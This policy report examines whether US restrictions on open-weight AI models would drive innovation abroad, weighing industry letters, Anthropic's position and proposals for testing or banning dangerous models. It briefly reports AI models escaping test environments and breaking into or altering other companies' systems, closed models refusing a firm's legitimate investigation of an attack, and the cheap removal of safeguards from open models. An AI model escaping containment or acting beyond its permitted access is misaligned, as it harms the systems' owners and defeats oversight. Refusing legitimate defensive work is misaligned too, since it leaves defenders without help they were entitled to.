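# Open-weight AI models and American competitiveness: would restrictions drive innovation abroad?

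## What open weights are and which restrictions are in dispute

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI publish such models in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish them in China. American officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should restrict these models. Opponents of restrictions argue that they would push AI researchers, companies and users out of the United States or towards foreign models. Others answer that the economic cost is small or that losses blamed on regulation have other causes, and that some models are too dangerous to publish. People on both sides often have different rules in mind and different ideas of what losing competitiveness would mean.

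### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model is a very large calculation that turns one piece of text into another. Its designers choose the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers in the calculation slightly each time to improve the output. These numbers are the parameters, which most people also call "weights". Anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them effectively has the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Anyone may download it, but few people own machines that can run it.

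The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of licensed hosts. Customers send requests to those servers, so the developer can monitor for abuse, refuse a request, change the model or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls, but a hospital or bank can then run the model on its own machines without sending its records to anyone. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, weighed this benefit against the loss of any means to monitor misuse.

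Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, requires developers to supply the code that produced the weights and information about the training data, and to let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Kimi K3 does not meet this standard. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, but a company whose business is selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison pointed out that Moonshot itself describes the model as "open weight". Much of what politicians and journalists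 call open source is only open-weight.

### Fine-tuning, hosting and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples to adjust its weights for a particular job. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model from a version of Kimi. Modification can also remove a developer's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of removing them from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees also warned that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. That would make any rule on using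 particular models hard to enforce.

Hosting means running a model on servers and giving others access to it. Only the developer and its licensees can host a closed model, but any company with the hardware can host an open-weight one, within the terms of the licence. On the day Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. Companies can therefore use a Chinese model without using a Chinese server. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and told Reuters that it uses Chinese models only through American providers, which keep its data separate. A law against sending data to China would not affect that arrangement.

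Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models because the student can give similar answers while being smaller and cheaper to run. Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a rival with enough accounts can distil a closed model by asking it a very large number of questions. The dispute over Chinese AI is partly about this practice. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation in July 2026 but condemned covert, large-scale distillation as theft. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic, in this way. If the accusation is right, a ban on publishing American weights would not have stopped the copying, because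 Moonshot needed only Fable's outputs.

### Release restrictions and use restrictions

Proposals to restrict open-weight models fall into two groups, and the public argument frequently runs them together.

A release restriction limits what developers under American law may publish. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of the agency's July 2024 report on open models, lists several forms: a ban on wide distribution, an export control on the weights, or a licence requirement for the firms that receive them. Mandatory testing before publication and developer liability for what others do with the weights are also release restrictions. All of these would apply to companies such as Meta and Nvidia.

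A use restriction limits which models, in practice Chinese ones, Americans may use, host or buy. Congress or an agency can bar government departments from buying them. The Commerce Department can place a developer on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which certain trade needs a licence. A rule can also make American hosts liable for security failures in the foreign models they run. It is uncertain how far an Entity List designation would reach, because the list mainly governs what Americans send to a foreign organisation, not what they receive from it, such as an open-weight model. Zhipu is already on the list, but anyone can download its newest model, as the House committees noted with alarm. A designation might work mainly by deterring American hosts and customers.

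If Congress required a licence before any American developer could publish the weights of a highly capable model, Nvidia would need permission to release the next model in its open-weight Nemotron series. Moonshot is outside the reach of American law, so it would not need a licence, and Anysphere could keep building with Moonshot's Kimi. Anyone judging such a rule would want to know whether developers would delay releases, stop publishing weights or move abroad, and whether their researchers would go with them.

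Suppose instead that the Commerce Department listed Moonshot and treated hosting Kimi K3 as forbidden without a licence. Anysphere would have to rebuild its product on another model, and DoorDash, the food-delivery company, would have to reroute the internal tasks it sends to Kimi. Nvidia could still publish its models freely and might gain some of Moonshot's customers. Assessing this rule requires evidence about prices, quality and how easily businesses can switch models. Proof that American start-ups save a great deal of money with Kimi would count heavily against the listing, but would be almost no help in predicting whether Nvidia's engineers would emigrate under a licensing regime. The licensing regime would tend to increase the Chinese share of the American market by reducing American competition, while the listing would tend to decrease it by restricting Chinese models.

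On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after the government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Commerce Department lifted the control on 30 June in return for security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Although this was an American export control on an American developer, it is weak evidence about restrictions on releasing open weights, because Anthropic could obey, and later restore the service, only because it controlled the servers. A developer cannot switch off weights it has already published, so an export control on open weights has to take effect before release. Such a control amounts to a ban on publication, because a developer cannot put a file on the open internet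 for Americans only.

Some proposals would restrict either release or use, depending on the developer. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, suggests that every model, American or Chinese, should have to pass safety tests before it can enter the American market. For Nvidia, that would be a condition on release. Moonshot could still publish its models in China whatever the result, so for those models the rule would affect only the Americans who host or buy them.

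### Four measures of competitiveness

The phrase "drive innovation overseas" comes from *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that Nvidia published on 24 July. The signatories used it to describe the effect of "premature restrictions on open models" but did not define it. The phrase could refer to at least four things, each of which can be measured separately.

One question is where AI researchers work, which can be measured by counting them by country or, better, by tracking individual moves before and after a change in the rules. A related but distinct question is where companies put their laboratories, train their models and publish the results. A firm can shift a project to a subsidiary in London or Toronto while most of its staff stay in California. It can also stay in the United States and stop publishing weights, which would be a loss to the open ecosystem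 but would not move any work overseas.

Analysts measure whose models people use by counting downloads, revenue or tokens, and these measures can give different results. Reuters reported that Chinese models took the top three places by tokens on OpenRouter in October 2026. But OpenRouter's figures cover only traffic that passes through it, so they leave out any use of a model on a company's own machines. The House committees concluded that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track.

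The last of the four is how much American users gain, meaning the money they save, the quality they get for their money, and the products that would not exist if only expensive models were available. This is the hardest to observe, because an analyst can see prices fall but also has to estimate what customers would have bought otherwise.

These measures can conflict. When Anysphere builds a coding model on Kimi, its customers benefit and the development work on Composer 2 happens at an American company, but the American share of underlying models falls. Blocking Kimi might reverse all three effects. People who agree on these facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a restriction harms American competitiveness, depending on whether they care mainly about the prices businesses pay or about dependence on China.

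### The events of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, at first only through its own service, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. The Chinese model closest to it in size, DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The release unsettled investors, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Moonshot claimed that K3 rivalled the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim was weaker for cyber abilities. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint evaluation that placed K3 significantly below other frontier models (the most capable at the time) in this area.

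Four days after the launch came a report on what Washington might do. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed a public advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
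- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and Kimi had given supporters of regulation new momentum. One source described a "slower and more durable" alternative to a formal ban, made up of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

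Axios relied on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported part of the story on the record that week, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft. The New York Times later reported that senior officials had also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises that reporting, the administration backed off for the time being after the technology industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive.

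Every one of these options was a use restriction on Chinese models. None would have stopped an American company from publishing weights.

The industry's protest was more general and mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM and Hugging Face, signed the letter on open weights and American leadership. They argued that open models spread the benefits of AI, sharpen competition and help defenders, and they asked the government to invest in shared resources and regulate with restraint. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August the version on Microsoft's website,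 *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories.

The signatories were thus defending open weights in general, when the reported threat was to Chinese open weights in particular. The two overlap because many of the best open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so a start-up that values cheap open models may in practice value Chinese ones. The signatories' interests also differ. Nvidia, Meta and Reflection publish open-weight models, so a release restriction would affect them directly. DoorDash, which signed later, uses the Chinese model Kimi, and so does Cursor, whose maker now belongs to SpaceX, another later signatory. DoorDash and SpaceX had more to lose from the options under discussion. All these companies could sign one letter only because it left out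 which restriction they opposed.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's position on 27 July, the day the weights of Kimi K3 appeared. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about his main security concerns. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His denial is in tension with the New York Times account that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, although a company can want some restrictions without wanting a ban.

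Amodei had in effect rejected the use restriction that officials were reportedly considering. He had also endorsed mandatory testing, a release restriction they were not considering, which would apply to American developers before they could publish a model. The letter does not make clear whether its signatories would consider such testing "premature." The White House handled release and use separately. Its framework for testing new models, which Axios described in early August, is voluntary and places no limits on open models after their release. The administration was still negotiating over restrictions on the use of Chinese models, which Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called "an access and procurement fight."

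## The case that restrictions would send innovation abroad

The signatories of the July 2026 letter asked policymakers to help AI by "avoiding premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They wrote nothing more on how innovation would leave. They gave no figure for the loss and named no company or researcher that had gone. For the reasoning one has to look elsewhere. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, gave the fullest version three months earlier. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and later signed the letter. With some help from other writers, their argument runs like this:

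1. A rule makes it costly or legally risky to publish weights.
2. American developers keep their weights private, or move the work to another country.
3. Foreign laboratories, which the rule does not bind, supply the open models that Americans no longer publish.
4. Users, follow-on researchers and skilled engineers gather around the foreign models.
5. Revenue follows them, and foreign developers set the technical standards on which everyone else builds.

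Each step depends on the one before, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step. Someone who gave each of the last four steps an 80% chance, assuming the previous step had happened, should give the whole sequence only about 41%. The rule could still do harm if the sequence stopped partway. If American developers stopped publishing and nobody abroad replaced them, American users would have fewer models to choose from.

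### Why a rule might stop publication

The argument's first step is its most persuasive. A law that requires developers to monitor a model's users or cut them off is inconvenient for a company with a closed model, but impossible to follow for one that has published its weights. Ramaswamy and Perault call such laws "bans in disguise". Their clearest example is a duty to revoke a user's licence, since open-source licences are irrevocable.

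Opponents of restrictions also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to protect their models against certain harmful misuse and modification, and to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be traced back to it. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank's commentary for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that a licensing regime would effectively close all models.

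This reasoning applies to some rules more than others. Mandatory testing before release, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours, does not require developers to control a model after release. Testing takes time and money, but an open-weight model can in principle pass. However, if testers assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards, it might fail where a closed model with the same abilities would pass. Economic arguments cannot settle whether that would be unfair discrimination or an accurate measure of the danger, because the dispute is about safety.

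### Withholding a model and moving abroad

If a rule does deter publication, a developer may simply close its model. Ramaswamy and Perault suggest this when they ask why a developer would accept extra regulatory risk if it could choose "the proprietary alternative". Moving abroad is a much larger step, and it would not help a developer avoid some rules. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Ramaswamy and Perault object that an open-weight developer anywhere in the world might have had to comply, because it cannot stop New Yorkers from running its model. If so, the rule would have given developers a strong reason to withhold weights but almost none to relocate. Developers do have a reason to leave if a rule applies only to those on American soil. Evidence on whether researchers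 and companies in fact leave comes later in the report.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians and researchers proposed licences and other limits on open models. Ramaswamy and Perault believe these proposals "likely cast a shadow" over open development in the United States and so helped China take the lead in open models.

Their own chronology makes this hard to accept as the main explanation. The proposals they list failed. The threat receded in 2024, when NTIA recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, and in 2025 the Trump administration endorsed open models outright. Yet the Chinese successes they describe date from 2025 and January 2026, after the threat had largely passed. Perhaps the threat had a delayed effect, since a company decides how it will release a model long before the model is finished. But private weights are also easier to charge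 for. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, a commentary of 10 August 2026, reports that venture capital investment in open-weight companies is far smaller than investment in OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers might have kept their best models closed for commercial reasons even if no legislator had ever mentioned licences.

### Whether foreign models would fill the gap

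Foreign laboratories would almost certainly keep publishing. Frank points out that their open models will remain available regardless of how American policy affects American developers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

This supports the opponents of restrictions less than it first seems to, because Chinese laboratories took this position while American developers were free to publish their models. A release restriction could therefore deprive the United States only of the models its developers would otherwise have published. If those models would have been weaker than Kimi K3, few users would notice their absence. A restriction would do the most damage if it took effect just as Nvidia or Reflection was about to catch up.

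### Whether users would stay with foreign models

The next claim is that whoever supplies the open models gains a lasting advantage. Ramaswamy and Perault use the term "default layer" of AI development for the models that others build on. The Brookings commentary describes one way such an advantage might grow. A model needs a harness, the software around it that turns it into a useful product, as Claude Code does for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic will build only a few harnesses for its own models, but anyone can build one for an open-weight model. Each new harness makes the model useful for more tasks, which should attract more users and builders.

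People who want to limit Chinese models share the worry about dependence. The chairmen of the House committees compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

Models are probably easier to replace than telephone masts. Frank reports that Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, announced it was leaving Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model, to save money. A company that can drop an American model for a Chinese one can presumably switch back when a better American one appears. Switching would be harder for companies that have fine-tuned a model, because they would have to repeat the training on the new one. The Brookings commentary itself predicts that people around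 the world will adopt the best models wherever they come from, and that American ones would spread widely if they matched the Chinese. If that is right, the US could recover a lost lead in open models, which makes the chain weaker than its defenders suggest.

The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators responded in a letter of 4 August, which appears in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). If companies cannot predict whether the government will suspend an American model, they wrote, "they will plan around that uncertainty". They warned that developers may delay deployment and customers may turn to Chinese models as a hedge. Their evidence was that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the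 suspension.

A share price reflects what investors expect, which may differ from what customers do, and other news can move it. The senators did not count any customers who had switched. They also objected to sudden and opaque decisions and asked Congress and the administration for a clear legal framework, so the episode is not an argument against a stable rule announced in advance. It does give businesses a reason to value open weights, because a bank that had downloaded a model would not have lost it on 12 June.

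### Where the money would go

The last step in the argument concerns revenue and standards, and the writers offer the least support for it. Ramaswamy and Perault expect an open ecosystem led by Americans to keep more "value creation" and talent in the United States, and they think whoever supplies the foundation can shape the norms built into it. But the developer of an open-weight model does not collect most of what others earn by hosting or building on it.

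Frank divides the industry into energy, chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications, and expects applications to produce the vast majority of future growth and consumer benefit. If so, an American company that builds a successful product on a Chinese model keeps most of the value at home. That is a good reason to let it use the model, but also a reason to think that the United States would lose less than the argument about innovation moving abroad implies if foreign developers supplied the weights. An opponent of both kinds of restriction would struggle to argue consistently that models are a small part of the value when defending access to Kimi, but that whoever makes the models captures the value when defending Nvidia's freedom to publish. Foreign developers' influence over standards and values might still matter, but that concern is separate from revenue.

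### What the July letter defends

Most of the letter, as published on Microsoft's website, is about the benefits of open weights. The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task, so they can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. They also argue that open weights increase competition, because many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, which creates rivalry among cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies as well as among developers. Customers, in their view, can keep their data, adapt the model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.

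The signatories' fourth argument is about security. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models, and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they could not see in a closed one. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

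The Brookings commentary gives a real example of a defender who needed an open model. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The company made progress with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A closed developer might have met the same need by relaxing its safeguards for trusted investigators. Amodei rejects the general claim. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders as the reverse, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

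Even if all four arguments are correct, they show only that Americans have a lot to gain from open weights, and so a lot to lose if a restriction took them away, not that any developer would leave the country. The arguments also apply to foreign weights. For example, a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own machines gets the same control from Qwen as from Nemotron. The letter therefore supports keeping open models available to Americans better than it supports its own prediction that innovation would move overseas.

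### Losing access to foreign models

A restriction on using open-weight models could push innovation abroad more directly. American companies would lose cheap models that their foreign competitors could still use, and their products would become more expensive or worse.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, written in response to the reports of July 2026, applies this argument to research. It argues that developers in different countries constantly improve one another's published work, and that if the United States put up a barrier, this exchange "would simply continue without" the Americans. The organisation adds that American security researchers and government evaluators would be unable to examine models that everyone else still could. Both points hold for a ban on downloading Chinese weights, but they are much weaker against a narrower measure, such as a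 procurement rule or a requirement that hosts accept liability, because researchers could still download and test the models. An exemption for research would also address most of the second concern, though it would not help businesses.

On 22 July, start-ups made the commercial case against restrictions in letters from the newly formed Little Tech Association to President Trump and other officials. According to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, nearly 200 companies joined, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, and asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. They wanted new American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", as quoted in HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Chinese technology site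 IT之家 (2026), in *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型*, reported that they called the cost of losing that access a "tax on intelligence". They argued that start-ups would pay more and have less choice, and that the gap with overseas rivals would widen as those rivals kept using the models.

The direction of this effect is easy to believe, since a company that loses its cheapest adequate supplier will usually pay more, but the size is harder to establish. Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI infrastructure start-up Particle, warned that hundreds of companies would collapse immediately, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. The association's executive director, Harry Godfrey, spoke of "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). But Godfrey was describing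 a ban on open models from every country, and the measures that officials had reportedly discussed were aimed at Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models alone would put a company out of business only if every American, French or closed substitute were too weak or too expensive for its product. That may well be true of some companies with thin margins, but a credible total would require counting them.

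The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for enterprise software companies, makes a more modest claim. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, wrote in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) that restricting the use of open models would raise costs, reduce competition and limit the value that businesses get from AI. She did not predict that any work would leave the country. She asked the government to keep its purchasing neutral between open and closed models, and to base legal responsibility on how an organisation deploys a system, whether or not its weights are public. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group took its case to lawmakers in December and again stressed lower costs across many industries. This is the easiest industry position to defend, because it depends only on the first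 effect of a use restriction, on prices and choice, and not on any of the later steps.

### The electric-vehicle analogy

The Brookings commentary compares a ban on Chinese open-weight models to American tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, which are so high that they amount to a ban. According to the commentary, the tariffs have raised prices, narrowed the choice for American buyers and reduced innovation in the United States, while Chinese manufacturers have rapidly come to dominate other markets. The commentary predicts the same effects from a ban on the models. This is its one historical comparison that readers might take as evidence for the whole argument that restrictions would send innovation abroad.

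A tariff is a barrier to imports, so it resembles a use restriction. Ford can still design an electric car, sell it at home and export it. A release restriction would be like requiring Ford to get a government licence before selling its most capable electric cars to anyone. Tariffs shelter domestic producers from competition, whereas a licence requirement would burden them, so the effect of tariffs on American carmakers is poor evidence about what a licensing rule would do to Nvidia. The commentary separately warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would cede leadership in open models to other countries, but the car example cannot support that warning.

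The analogy has gaps even as evidence about use restrictions. The commentary does not compare the outcome with what would have happened without the tariffs, and Chinese carmakers might have won those foreign markets anyway. Stopping a car at a port is also far easier than stopping people from copying a file, so some users would get around a ban on Chinese models. The ban would then do less harm to determined users but also less good for national security. Its effect on innovation could be positive or negative. The commentary argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate, and a company without strong rivals may indeed put less effort into improving its products. But an American open-weight developer such as Reflection would also gain a larger home market, which might attract investment that it cannot get while Kimi is available.

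The comparison with cars works best as a warning about prices, since protecting domestic producers from a cheaper rival usually makes their customers pay more. The commentary also warns that bans invite retaliation, a point that does not depend on the comparison. ChinaTechNews reported that Beijing threatened on 27 July to retaliate for any American penalties on Chinese AI companies.

### What the signatories gain

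Forlini wrote that she was "not buying" the industry's talk of democracy and American leadership, because everyone who had spoken against a ban had a business interest in preventing it. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that models run on, so more capable free models bring it more customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are large Nvidia customers but are trying to depend on it less, and Forlini suggested that users of open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. AI News made the same point about Nvidia, IBM and Dell, and added that they profit regardless of which laboratory produced the weights.

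Cloud and hosting companies are in a similar position. CoreWeave rents out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI run models for customers. Each open-weight release gives them a new product they did not have to train. Companies that build applications want cheaper models. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

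Some of the support also overlaps. Y Combinator signed the July letter and joined the start-ups' appeal. The American Innovators Network, another signatory of the July letter, is a start-up group that launched with Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, and both also signed under their own names. The long list of signatories is evidence of wide support in the industry, but because of these ties, the number of names overstates the number of independent judgements.

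None of this refutes the argument, because whether a licensing rule would deter publication depends on the rule and on how developers would respond, not on Nvidia's profits. The companies that a rule would affect are also the ones most likely to know how it would affect them, so a policymaker who ignored every interested party would lose much of the available information. That policymaker would also have to ignore Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with cheap open ones. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell closed models too, which makes their support a little more informative, although Forlini thinks that OpenAI may mainly fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

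A speaker's financial interest matters most when readers can't check the claim themselves. Anyone can check the reasoning about irrevocable licences, but a founder's forecast that hundreds of companies would collapse, or an unsupported claim that innovation would go overseas, deserves less trust when the speaker would profit from being believed. A signatory's interest can also differ widely from the aim in the letter's title. Nvidia gains as much when an American data centre buys its chips to run Kimi K3 as when the data centre buys them to run an American model.

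## The case for limits on the most dangerous models

Most supporters of limits are concerned with the few models that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Hardly anyone openly campaigns for a ban on all open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, looked for the leaders of such a campaign and found nobody who admitted to being one. Anthropic wants the law to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Others would also ban developers from publishing the weights of a model that proves too dangerous.

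### Anthropic's position

In his 27 July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them, and businesses, developers and researchers all benefit from them. He worries about two dangers, and thinks a ban on American use of Chinese models would address neither.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and he suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry. He wants to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thinks it cannot make enough chips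 of its own to overtake the United States. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls. He estimates that distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

His second fear is misuse and models that act against their developers' intentions. He accepts that open weights may be riskier here, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would miss them. He would instead test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences against a pandemic take years even in the best case. He does not assume that open models would fail the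 tests, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer.

Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails a mandatory test. Astral Codex Ten found his wording ambiguous on this point, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A developer might fix some faults and retest the model. But if the danger comes from what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, the test either has no consequence or amounts to a ban on publishing that model. Anthropic can truthfully deny that it wants a ban on all open weights and still favour a rule that would keep the most capable models private.

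### Forbidding publication

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail them, including open-weight ones. He agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test of version 1.1, a closed model, an outside testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the new version from tests that the government wants for closed models just because Meta made a business decision to release its weights. He would enforce a ban by targeting the platforms that distribute weights,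 such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies that run the models. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach hosts abroad, and hopes for an agreement with China.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the model that an attacker could make from the weights. Evaluators would deliberately fine-tune an open model for harm and measure the worst result. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the common objection that testing the original model is pointless because anyone can strip its safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, which is a weak answer because a closed model's developer can still watch for abuse and cut off a customer. For the same reason, an open model tested this way would count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed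 one.

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese open-weight developer also known as Zhipu. They would let a developer publish a model freely if even its modified versions posed an acceptable risk. For a riskier model, they suggest a staged release or access for vetted researchers only. If a model crosses a "red line", for example in its ability to assist a biological attack, they say the developer should suspend the release. The threshold depends on society's defences. If DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous sequences, a model once too risky to publish might become safe enough.

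Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners for testing, then to more users through its own service, and published the weights last. The framework is voluntary, so it cannot replace MacCarthy's ban, but it shows that a company known for publishing weights accepts that it should sometimes withhold them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also ties openness to the results of a risk assessment, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users.

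Any limit on the most dangerous models needs a definition of "too dangerous". *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* discusses a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy. A model meets it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that one of its closed models had reached that level. Most of the limits in The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a set of policy options on biological risk, would apply only after the government had concluded that open weights posed an unacceptable risk.

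Astral Codex Ten says open weights are probably unsustainable in the long run, but argues against spending political effort on a ban now. The post predicts that criminals would cause smaller disasters first and that governments would then react quickly. There should be such a warning because AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. But the post concedes that the warning might never come, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast. That is a serious weakness in a policy of waiting, since nobody can recall published weights, whereas a government can lift a limit later.

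People who fear AI most do not always want to restrict open weights. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced development until a new federal regulator sets up a process for reviewing models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) also wants frontier development to stop but sees no need to ban open models, arguing that they are too weak to start improving themselves. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models.

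### Why supporters expect little economic loss

Supporters of limits expect the rules to affect very few developers. Amodei endorsed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Bills in Congress also set high thresholds, and few companies in the world train models on that scale. One bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Another would generally cover systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

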